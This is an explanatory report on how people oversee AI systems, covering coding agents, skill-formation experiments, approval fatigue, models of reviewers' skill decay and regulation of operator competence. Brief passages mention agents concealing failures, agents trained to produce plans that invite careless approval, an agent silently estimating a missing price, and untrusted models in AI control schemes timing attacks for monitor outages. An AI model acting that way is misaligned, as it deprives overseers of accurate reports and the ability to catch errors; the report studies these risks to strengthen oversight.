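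Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and schedule periods with the AI switched off. The measurements would show whether unaided detection is declining. Switching the AI off may not be enough to prevent a decline, because the Polish doctors were already working without it in nearly half of their examinations.

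## Programmers who work with AI assistants and agents

Programmers can hand over much more of their job to AI than a doctor does in a colonoscopy, where the AI only marks places for the doctor to look at. A coding assistant answers questions and writes pieces of code on request. A coding agent reads a project's files, changes them, runs the program and tries to fix its own errors. The programmer decides what to build, judges the result and steps in when the agent goes wrong.

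### How far machines now adapt

Nobody programs an AI agent's steps in advance. This challenges the usual argument for keeping people in automated systems, which is that machines are brittle and people supply the flexibility.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares models with people by the length of the tasks they can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's *time horizon* as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would increase it tenfold in a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March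 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A task that takes a skilled person 27 hours probably includes obstacles that nobody listed beforehand, so a model that completes it must have some ability to adapt. But a time horizon measures how long tasks are, not how novel they are, and a model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length. If the risk of failure were the same for every hour of work, the model would complete about 90 percent of four-hour tasks, and somebody would still have to find the 10 percent that it failed.

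The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other leading models. Paying clients set these projects, so success on them is better evidence of adaptability than success on a uniform test. The best model still fell short of the professional on most of them.

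OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October, agents working inside the company completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Both kinds of task are routine at an AI company, so someone who has seen an agent do well at one could easily expect too much of it at the other.

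Models do worse on tasks that have no automatic check for success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding success, and success is easier to reward in mathematics and coding than in choosing a research direction.

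The old premise that people supply the flexibility in automated systems is out of date for much of programming, where machines now supply a good deal of it. The machines still fail often, and their failures don't follow the pattern a person would expect. People therefore have plenty to check, and they also have to solve problems that a capable machine has already failed to solve.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

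Programmers learn to recognise bad code partly by writing and fixing code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people still learn this when an AI assistant helps them. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding tools, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship.

The 52 programmers in the study had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All could search the web, and half, chosen at random, also got a chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions when asked. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and were told to work as fast as they could. They then took a quiz, without AI, that tested whether they could find errors, read code and understand the library's main ideas.

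The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percent, so its exact size is a little uncertain. The gap was statistically significant (p = 0.010) and fairly large, at about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. However, everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

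The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs to check an AI's code. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one, and had to resolve them on their own. Shen and Tamkin think this is how that group learned.

The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted them into six groups.

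| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
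| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

On average, the 12 people in the top three rows scored about 33 percent. The 12 in the bottom three scored about 69 percent, much the same as people who had no AI. People seem to have learned more when they used AI to understand the code than when they used it to avoid the problem. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference.

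The groups were very small, and participants chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more eager to learn. The session took about an hour, and nobody's job depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require less from the user, but they did not test any agents.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

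None of these programmers knew Trio beforehand, so none of them lost a skill. They are like Bainbridge's recruits who have never run the plant by hand, rather than veterans whose skill has faded. This matters for employers because practice may restore a veteran's skill, but recruits need to be taught. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly distinguishes using a skill from forming one. It notes that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' records cover huge numbers of users but do not show what they have learned. It does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

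Other recent studies fit the idea that how people use AI matters. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which participants took a test without AI, worked on puzzles with AI help available, and then took another test without it. People who had asked for help did worse on the final test, and they asked more often when help was cheaper. This doesn't show that the help caused their lower scores, because people who ask for help may be those who find the puzzles hard.

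Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website that does not enforce limits on AI use, from 2018 to 2025. Yao linked these users to entrants in two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results were consistent with the supervised contests admitting people who used AI alongside practice and screening out those who used it instead of practice. On Codeforces, both groups could produce equally good work.

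Researchers who want to measure what people can do without AI have to supervise them. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, after stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. The researchers then changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

These studies did not test experienced programmers before and after months of work with agents, so it is unknown whether such programmers have lost any of their unaided skill.

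### How programmers supervise agents

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents. Most had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers' oversight began before the agent started work, when they wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. When a plan repeatedly failed to capture what was needed, one developer would write the most important piece of code by hand and let the agent continue from there.

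These preparations belong partly to the adapting role, because developers were supplying requirements that the agent could not infer. One developer gave the example of a program for a journey with a stop along the way. An agent told about the stop would hard-code that particular stop, while a good programmer would let the user set how long to stay.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. Correcting an agent partway through often failed, and one developer had learned to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

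Most of the checking came afterwards, and it was hard. One developer spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size, because the agent had written the code. Whenever the agent fixed one problem, developers felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. Some still read every line of important code, but many relied on shortcuts:

- They judged the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
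- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read. Some shortcuts are safer than others. A good set of tests provides independent evidence about the code, like the pressure gauge in the chemical plant, although less so if the agent wrote the tests. A plan shows only what the agent intended. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the riskiest, because it removes the check where the developer is least likely to notice a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought it looked fine, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go".

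The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the developers were giving agents fairly small tasks. That may be why they saw little need to watch them. It is unclear how well their methods would work for tasks that would take a person several days. The interviews also cannot show how many errors these developers missed. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, of whom 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code. These worries concern people's roles both as a check and as a source of adaptability, though they are not measurements of how often either problem occurs.

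### Experiments on catching an agent's mistakes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The tasks were everyday ones that did not involve programming, so every participant had the basic knowledge to do them.

One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and read a log of its actions. Ten of the 12 completed attempts still gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants caught this, but none of them arrived at the correct total.

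The second study compared ways of summarising what the agent had done. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65 percent of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries covered different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include an error such as a misread price.

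The researchers then built a display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the agent's log and compared it with the original display. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table's first two rows follow from the averages the researchers published.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that they rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
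| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help anyone catch more errors. Its small advantage in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People may have worked faster with it, although the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. They were also more confident when they were wrong, perhaps because the display put green ticks beside requirements that the agent had assessed as met. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate improvement, but it does show that a display can make checking feel easier without making it better.

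### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, which puts the user in the loop. A long task can produce so many requests that users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which developers call *approval fatigue*. These users resemble the C-RAM gun operator who presses the button out of habit, but a programmer may face far more requests, most of them harmless.

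Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93 percent of the requests made by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. That figure alone doesn't prove fatigue, because a perfectly attentive user would approve just as many if 93 percent of the requests were sensible. An approval rate cannot show whether people refuse the bad requests, which is what matters.

Users can also let the agent act without asking, which puts them on the loop. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code did this in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and intervening when necessary.

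Experienced users may be aiming their checks better. Someone who knows where an agent tends to fail can ignore routine file changes and step in when it starts to redesign the database. Loft saw something similar in aviation and defence, where people learned which circumstances cause trouble. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses, though the researchers were studying their experience, not how many marking errors they caught.

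The same figures could also be consistent with weaker checking. When users stop approving actions one by one, they will express some objections by interrupting the agent instead of refusing an action, so interruptions would rise even if users objected no more often than before. An interruption also comes after the agent has started, which may be too late if it has deleted something. People interrupt for other reasons, such as remembering a requirement they forgot to mention. Experienced users liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from the others from the beginning.

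It is unknown whether experience makes people better or worse at checking agents. Anthropic could find out by planting the same harmful actions in the sessions of new and experienced users who had agreed to a test, and counting how many of the actions each group stopped in time.

### Does overseeing harm the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise agents have too much to read, so they approve the agents' work without much thought. Because they no longer do the work themselves, they understand it less and their skills fade, which makes them worse supervisors. Companies may then train agents on these approvals, and the agents would learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that invite more careless approvals.

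The evidence they cite is much stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence about agents | Evidence from other technology |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot review everything and approve out of habit | Interviews, users' own accounts and companies' documentation | Research on complacency and automation bias |
| They lose track of work they do not do themselves | Developers' remarks about code that an agent wrote | Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment |
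| Their skills fade | No study that tests the same people over time | The Polish colonoscopy study, surveys about critical thinking and a study of people writing essays with a chatbot |
| Training on their approvals makes agents harder to check | Research showing that agents can conceal failures | Studies of chatbots that flatter their users |

The evidence about agents shows that people often supervise them badly, but not that the same people used to do it better. That claim depends on the third row, where the evidence comes from other kinds of work and, in the colonoscopy study, has several possible explanations. The agent evidence in the first two rows also relies on the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a hypothesis. It is plausible wherever a company counts approval as success, but they do not report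 a case in which someone observed the full cycle.

Programmers' skills may fade because they stop writing code. If so, overseeing agents would do harm mainly by taking up time they once spent practising, and a programmer who codes in the morning and reviews an agent's work in the afternoon might lose very little.

Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Overseeing an agent is harder than evaluating search results. But their argument also relies on users' complaints that they cannot stay engaged, which don't show that the problem will last. The changing habits of Claude Code users suggest that people do adapt in some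 way, though nobody knows yet whether the new habits help them catch more errors.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the view that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but say that people still need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and that explanations can create unearned trust. The web-browsing experiments support them, since participants were more confident in wrong answers with the improved display and caught no more errors.

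The third view is that people will not need to supervise agents once developers make them reliably do what users want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated this, that laws require oversight now, and that different users want conflicting things, so some failures are unavoidable. They add that training on people's preferences could make matters worse if people prefer agreeable answers to correct ones. These are good reasons to keep supervising today's agents, but they are weaker against the narrower claim that an agent may become so reliable at one kind of task that approving each step adds nothing. Waymo made a similar judgment about driving when it took safety drivers out of its cars.

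### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues recommend changes to the software and to how organisations use it. They do not test any of these changes on people who oversee agents, so the evidence for them comes from other settings.

Some proposals deliberately slow the user down. A reviewer might have to write down an opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question about what would change their mind. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures can reduce overreliance on AI advice. It also suggested that people may dislike them, which is a problem for a company that wants customers to enjoy its product.

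Other proposals would use programmers' attention more carefully. An agent could finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review, while software checks whatever does not need judgement. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 users preferred to check in at important milestones. Reviewing work in larger units would leave programmers with fewer requests to approve, but each would take longer to judge properly.

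Organisations could plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security uses the same method, adding images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of luggage. Planting errors measures checking directly and can show when someone needs a break or more training. It could reduce users' trust in the agent, as Bainbridge warned, but probably by less if the system reveals the errors straight after the review. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviews take and how often people disagree with the agent. They acknowledge that managers could misuse the data, and that people may start working to improve the numbers. For example, a reviewer under pressure to disagree more often could reject good code.

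They also call for regular breaks, rotation between tasks and periods of work without AI. Laboratory research on vigilance supports breaks. The closest evidence for periods without AI is the 1996 flight simulation, which found a benefit from ten minutes of manual control but involved only familiar faults. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that an easier measure for people who are still learning is to have them ask the AI for explanations, but researchers would still need to test whether the benefit lasts beyond an hour.

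Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to reward careful review and to choose overseers who know the subject and don't benefit from approval. A programmer with a deadline does benefit, because accepting the agent's code is the quickest way to finish.

### Redirecting an agent

A programmer supervising an agent can often use the same knowledge to check its code and to help with problems the agent can't solve alone. In Trio, some functions do nothing until another part of the program waits for them to run. Beginners forget this, and several people in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned it from the resulting error. Someone who understands the rule can spot the omission in an agent's code. If the agent gets stuck on an unfamiliar problem because operations are running in the wrong order, the same person can suggest where the program should wait. Someone who let the AI write everything may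 be unable to do either.

The developer who did not know Go was in this position. They could see that the feature worked, but they would have struggled to find a hidden flaw or to suggest another approach if the agent had failed. Some developers try to get around this by giving the same job to two different agents and trusting the answer if both agree. This helps when the agents make different mistakes, but not when they make the same one.

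Redirecting an agent usually takes more than noticing its error. The three people who spotted the made-up ticket price knew enough to distrust the total but did not produce the right one. A study that counts only the errors people notice will therefore overestimate how well they can correct an agent.

People also contribute their knowledge of what they want, which doesn't depend on technical skill. The aquarium charges local residents a different price, and only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they were not residents. Other participants changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing the first results. A more capable agent could ask better questions, but it would still need people to answer them.

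Programmers are likely to lack technical knowledge when agents take them into unfamiliar work. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri et al., 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about what AI had newly made possible for them. About 37 percent described work that had previously been beyond their reach. The paper argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so the developer has to provide the judgement. This leaves developers supervising agents on the work they know least about, though some said they were learning new skills from AI as they went, which may close the gap.

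## How much checking skill an organisation keeps when its tools improve

A company that wants its programmers to keep catching an agent's mistakes could pay them to do some of their work without AI. The better its automated checks are, the less it gains from this expense. In Gan and Gan's mathematical model of the decision, an organisation that foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error can still find it cheapest to let its reviewers' skill decline once it has a better checker.

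### Skill as a stock that runs down

The model describes an organisation that looks for one kind of error, such as a security flaw in changes to its software. An automated checker helps its reviewers but is sometimes out of service. The reviewers' skill, *K*, shrinks unless the organisation renews it:

*K* next period = *qK* + *u*

Here *q* is the share of skill that survives from one period to the next, and *u* is the new skill that people gain from practice and training. Training costs money, and practice means doing some work by hand that a machine would do faster. The organisation chooses *u* to minimise the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors, now and in the future.

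To work out how many errors a given level of skill catches, Gan and Gan use signal detection theory, a standard account of how people tell a signal from noise. A flawed change usually looks more suspicious to a reviewer than a sound one, but some sound changes look bad and some flawed ones look fine. The quantity *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the average flawed change and the average sound one, measured in standard deviations. It depends on three sources of evidence:

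*d′*² = *B* + *K* + *G*

*B* is what people would notice without special training, and *G* is what the checker contributes. In the illustration below, *G* is zero during an outage.

Reviewers reject every change that looks more suspicious than some cut-off. If the cut-off lies *z* standard deviations above the average sound change, they catch this share of the flawed ones:

Φ(*d′* − *z*)

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Reviewers who accept false alarms on 5 percent of sound changes have a cut-off of 1.645.

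### Why a better checker makes extra skill worth less

The table uses the values that Gan and Gan chose for *B* and for three checkers, and shows what happens when the reviewers' skill rises from 1 to 2.

| Checker | Errors caught when *K* = 1 | Errors caught when *K* = 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (outage) | 29.9% | 44.2% | 14.3 points |
| Less informative | 58.9% | 68.3% | 9.4 points |
| Intermediate | 86.3% | 89.8% | 3.5 points |
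| More informative | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 points |

The best automated checker leaves so few errors that more skilled reviewers have almost nothing left to catch. Their skill is still valuable during an outage, but the organisation has to pay for it all the time, so it pays for less skill.

In symbols, let *m* be the chance of missing an error while the checker works. The result requires that

∂²*m* / ∂*K* ∂*G* > 0

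Extra skill always lowers *m*. The inequality means that it lowers *m* by less when the checker is better.

These managers have already allowed for skills fading, so warning them about it would change nothing. In the usual explanation of deskilling, by contrast, managers overlook the problem or operators grow complacent.

The argument holds only if reviewers add information while the checker is working. Otherwise, the checker's quality doesn't affect the value of their skill. The reviewers' evidence and the checker's must also simply add together. This condition may fail if a tool reports obscure problems that only an expert can interpret, since that could make expertise more valuable.

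Third, extra evidence must bring diminishing returns. In this model it always does if reviewers accept a false-alarm rate above 2.28 percent. With a stricter limit, returns can increase while people catch fewer than half of the errors, because most flawed changes fall short of the high cut-off and more evidence brings many of them closer to it. Even then, a better checker lowers investment in skill if the checker and the untrained baseline together catch at least half of the errors.

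### What happens when the checker fails

Gan and Gan give an example in which reviewers lose 15 percent of their skill each period. The checker is down 20 percent of the time, in outages averaging about eight periods. The figures come from a simulation with parameters chosen for illustration. Each organisation in the table has just gone a long time without an outage.

| | Less informative checker | Intermediate checker | More informative checker |
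|---|---|---|---|
| Share of practice kept | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Skill (*K*) | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when the outage starts | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught 1 period later | 75.6% | 56.7% | 36.2% |
| Errors caught 5 periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors caught 10 periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

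The organisation with the best checker has stopped routine practice altogether and relies on a little training. When the checker fails, that organisation catches 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest checker. The gap of more than 53 percentage points shrinks to about 39 after one period, 15 after five and 6 after ten.

This recovery is quick because skill formed in one period counts in the next. The length of a period is also unspecified, so the organisation would take ten weeks to nearly catch up if a period is a week, or two and a half years if it is three months.

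Across working periods and outages together, the organisation with the best automated checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, and the one with the weakest misses 15.0 percent. During outages alone, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3 percent and the one with the weakest misses 23.0 percent. Letting skill decline is therefore reasonable if the aim is to keep total costs low, but a poor choice if the organisation has promised that its staff can take over.

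An organisation could instead set a minimum level of skill, such as being able to catch half of the errors without the checker. In the example, organisations with the two weaker checkers already keep this much skill, so the minimum doesn't raise their costs. With the best checker, it raises costs by about 15 percent.

Making organisations bear the harm they cause helps them keep their checking skill, but it is not always enough. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors at the start of an outage, while one that bears all of it catches 50 percent. But the organisation with the best checker falls far below the minimum even though it bears all the harm.

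The share of time that a checker works is also a poor guide to how ready people are. Two checkers might each be down 20 percent of the time, one in many short outages and the other in a few long ones. Long outages make skill more valuable once one has begun, because the checker will probably still be down next period, but less valuable while the checker works. An organisation facing long outages therefore has the most reason to rebuild skill during an outage, when it already needs that skill.

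All these averages assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. An attacker could wait for an outage, when the organisation with the best checker may miss 78.5 percent of errors. Gan and Gan apply this reasoning to schemes for supervising AI models that developers do not trust. In these schemes, a weaker, trusted model picks out suspicious outputs for people to audit. The schemes assume that an audit always exposes an attack. A scheme becomes less safe if its auditors lose skill, even when its software and budget stay the same.

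### How large a reserve must be

Retraining staff when an outage begins cannot help with decisions made before the training takes effect. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and must wait four periods for new training to take effect. It must make its first four decisions after the outage begins with the skill it already has.

| Periods since the outage began | Skill if it starts at 1 | Skill if it starts at 1.372 |
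|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

The required starting stock is 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. The wait is four periods, but skill decays only three times between the first decision and the fourth, and the new training counts by the fifth. In general, if training takes *L* periods to count, the organisation needs to start with 1/*q*^(*L* − 1) times the required level. At the same rate of decay, a wait of twelve periods would mean starting with more than three times the required level.

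The reserve can be smaller if people regain skill by checking work by hand during the outage, or if more help is already due to arrive. For example, a starting stock of 1 would be enough if trainees were due to add 0.1 each period. The organisation may also be able to postpone the work, call in outside experts or use a second checker.

### Accepting more false alarms

Reviewers can also catch more errors by rejecting more work. In the example, the organisation with the best checker has a skill of 0.48 and a baseline of 0.25, so during an outage *d′* is the square root of 0.73, or about 0.854.

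- With false alarms on 5 percent of sound work, the cut-off is 1.645. Reviewers catch Φ(0.854 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.791), or 21.5 percent of errors.
- With false alarms on 20 percent, the cut-off is 0.842. They catch Φ(0.854 − 0.842) = Φ(0.012), or about 50.5 percent. Without rounding the skill level, the result is 50.6 percent.

The reviewers have not become better at telling flawed work from sound work. The lower cut-off happens to be almost exactly the average for flawed changes, so about half of them now exceed it.

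Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes contain an error. The reviewers would catch about 10 instead of 4, but they would reject 196 sound changes instead of 49, or roughly 25 extra false alarms for each extra error caught. A software team might accept this for a few days and delay its releases. A Patriot crew had much less freedom to accept false alarms, because holding fire on a real missile could be fatal.

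### When people matter only if the AI fails

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model a similar decision in *Managing the Human Fallback*, but give people a different job. A firm has an AI that does a task better than its worker does, and when the AI fails, the worker does the task alone. Routing more of the work through the worker lowers output now but preserves skill.

They distinguish two kinds of AI progress. *Capability* is how good the AI's output is when it works, and *reliability* is how often it works. Suppose training would let a worker complete an extra 10 percent of tasks correctly. That skill adds 3.5 percent to future output if the AI will fail 35 percent of the time, but only 0.5 percent if it will fail 5 percent of the time. The AI's future capability does not affect this gain. So when workers cannot move to another employer, a firm invests less in their skill if it expects the AI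 to become more reliable, but invests the same if it expects the AI to become only more capable.

Gan and Gan find that a better checker reduces investment even if it fails as often as before. The other model gives a different result because its worker only lowers the AI's output until the AI fails, whereas Gan and Gan's reviewers always contribute some evidence. Radiologists who examine X-rays alongside software are closer to those reviewers, and staff who take over during a breakdown are closer to the worker in the other model. Both models may be too simple about people who work alongside a machine. Gan and Gan's reviewers combine their own evidence with the checker's perfectly, but real people sometimes overrule correct advice or follow wrong advice.

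Singh and colleagues also put one of Bainbridge's ironies into a formula. In their model, people learn partly by doing the task when the AI fails, so a more reliable AI gives them less practice. With the rates of learning and forgetting from one of their examples, if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, a worker must stay involved in about 57 percent of the work to keep their skill. If it fails 5 percent of the time, they must stay involved in 92 percent. The exact numbers depend on the equation chosen for learning.

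In one model, the firm aims for a skill level that is good enough for emergencies. It involves its least skilled workers most and lets the skills of workers well above that level decline. In another model, workers can change employers, and the firm may do the opposite because jobs that build valuable skills attract skilled workers. A more capable AI can then lead the firm to involve workers more. Neither model has been fitted to a real firm's records.

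### What the skill model leaves out

Gan and Gan's model covers only part of the checking role. To use it, the organisation has to name the error in advance and know when a checker has missed it. The chemical plant could use the model to plan for a drifting temperature sensor, because an examiner can simulate that fault and count how many operators notice. Nobody can calculate *d′* for an impurity that no one has thought of, and an operator who spotted it would still have to work out what to do next. The model therefore cannot show whether people who keep their checking skill also remain able to adapt.

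Even for a named error, reviewers may face unfamiliar cases during an outage. A code checker might stop working properly because programmers have started using a new language, which the reviewers may not know either. Their scores on the old kind of code would then overestimate how well they can cope. Gan and Gan's model also leaves out automation bias, situation awareness and coordination between people, so skilled reviewers could still fail in ways it does not predict.

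### Do the rules secure skill or attendance?

Some regulators already require people to practise. Under US federal regulations (eCFR, *Subpart F—Licenses*), a nuclear power reactor operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction before returning, including a full tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures.

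The shift minimum mostly ensures that operators are present. They must actively perform their functions, but on a quiet shift at a highly automated plant, this may be largely monitoring. The 40-hour requirement also sets no minimum score, although the plant must certify that the operator's qualifications are current.

Operators must also pass a written examination and an annual operating test, which test skill more directly. In the operating test, they must demonstrate a broad sample of required actions. Under the standard programme, they practise every year for emergencies such as a loss of coolant or electrical power. Every two years, they also practise for malfunctions in an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction and for failures of nuclear instruments. Much of this can take place on a simulator. The regulator may instead approve a programme a plant has designed through a "systems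 approach to training", so the list varies between plants.

These exercises prepare operators to handle known emergencies and may help them recognise a faulty instrument. They do not show how operators would cope with a failure that nobody anticipated. Passing the operating test also does not show what share of faults an operator would notice without warning.

*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported in September that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had proposed more flexibility in licensing reactor control-room staff. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists the operator licensing rules among those the proposal would affect. Neither account specifies whether the shift minimum or the annual test would change.

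US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days, according to Gan and Gan. This rule ensures recent practice of two important manoeuvres, but it sets no standard for how well the pilot performs them. The long-haul pilots in *Flying the Needles* landed often enough to satisfy the rule, yet were less precise than short-haul pilots. The rule also doesn't cover navigation without the flight computer, where Casner's 747 pilots were weakest.

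The EU's AI Act requires competence but doesn't specify a number of hours or a test. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The amendments that Orrick described postpone such obligations to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III.

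| Rule | Practice required | Proof of skill required |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter, plus drills | Written examination and annual operating test |
| US airline pilots' recent-experience rule | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | None in this rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None | None; it covers the system's design |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | No set amount | Competence, but with no set test |

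Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence, not just to be present. But Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how people should maintain this competence once AI does the routine work, or how to verify it for periods when an automated component is down. An organisation could present a training certificate from years earlier, and a regulator would have no set score to compare it with.

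It is also unclear whose competence an organisation should test. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between a radiologist who corrects one AI report, a developer who checks thousands of reports for a decline in accuracy, and a compliance officer who can order the hospital to retrain the model. Each needs different skills, so the number of overseers is a poor measure of how well an organisation can check its tools. Academic conferences have a similar problem. Between 2024 and 2025, the machine-learning conference ICLR more than doubled its list of reviewers, while submissions rose by about 60 percent. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32 percent, so each handled more papers on average.

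### Measuring skill that people may need later

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations borrow three elements from the reactor rules: a minimum amount of checking without the tool, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the standard. They would base the minimum on the share of errors people must catch, not on hours.

Organisations that supervise AI agents could plant known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues also recommend. Gan and Gan suggest mixing these with already verified work and recording false alarms as well as misses, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The same people would take the test with and without the checker, on new cases each time, and the organisation would also score the checker alone.

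A fall in people's scores when they work without the checker suggests that they are losing skill. If the checker helps them less than its own score predicts, they may be deferring to it or duplicating what it finds. A fall in the checker's own score can reveal a failure that triggered no alarm.

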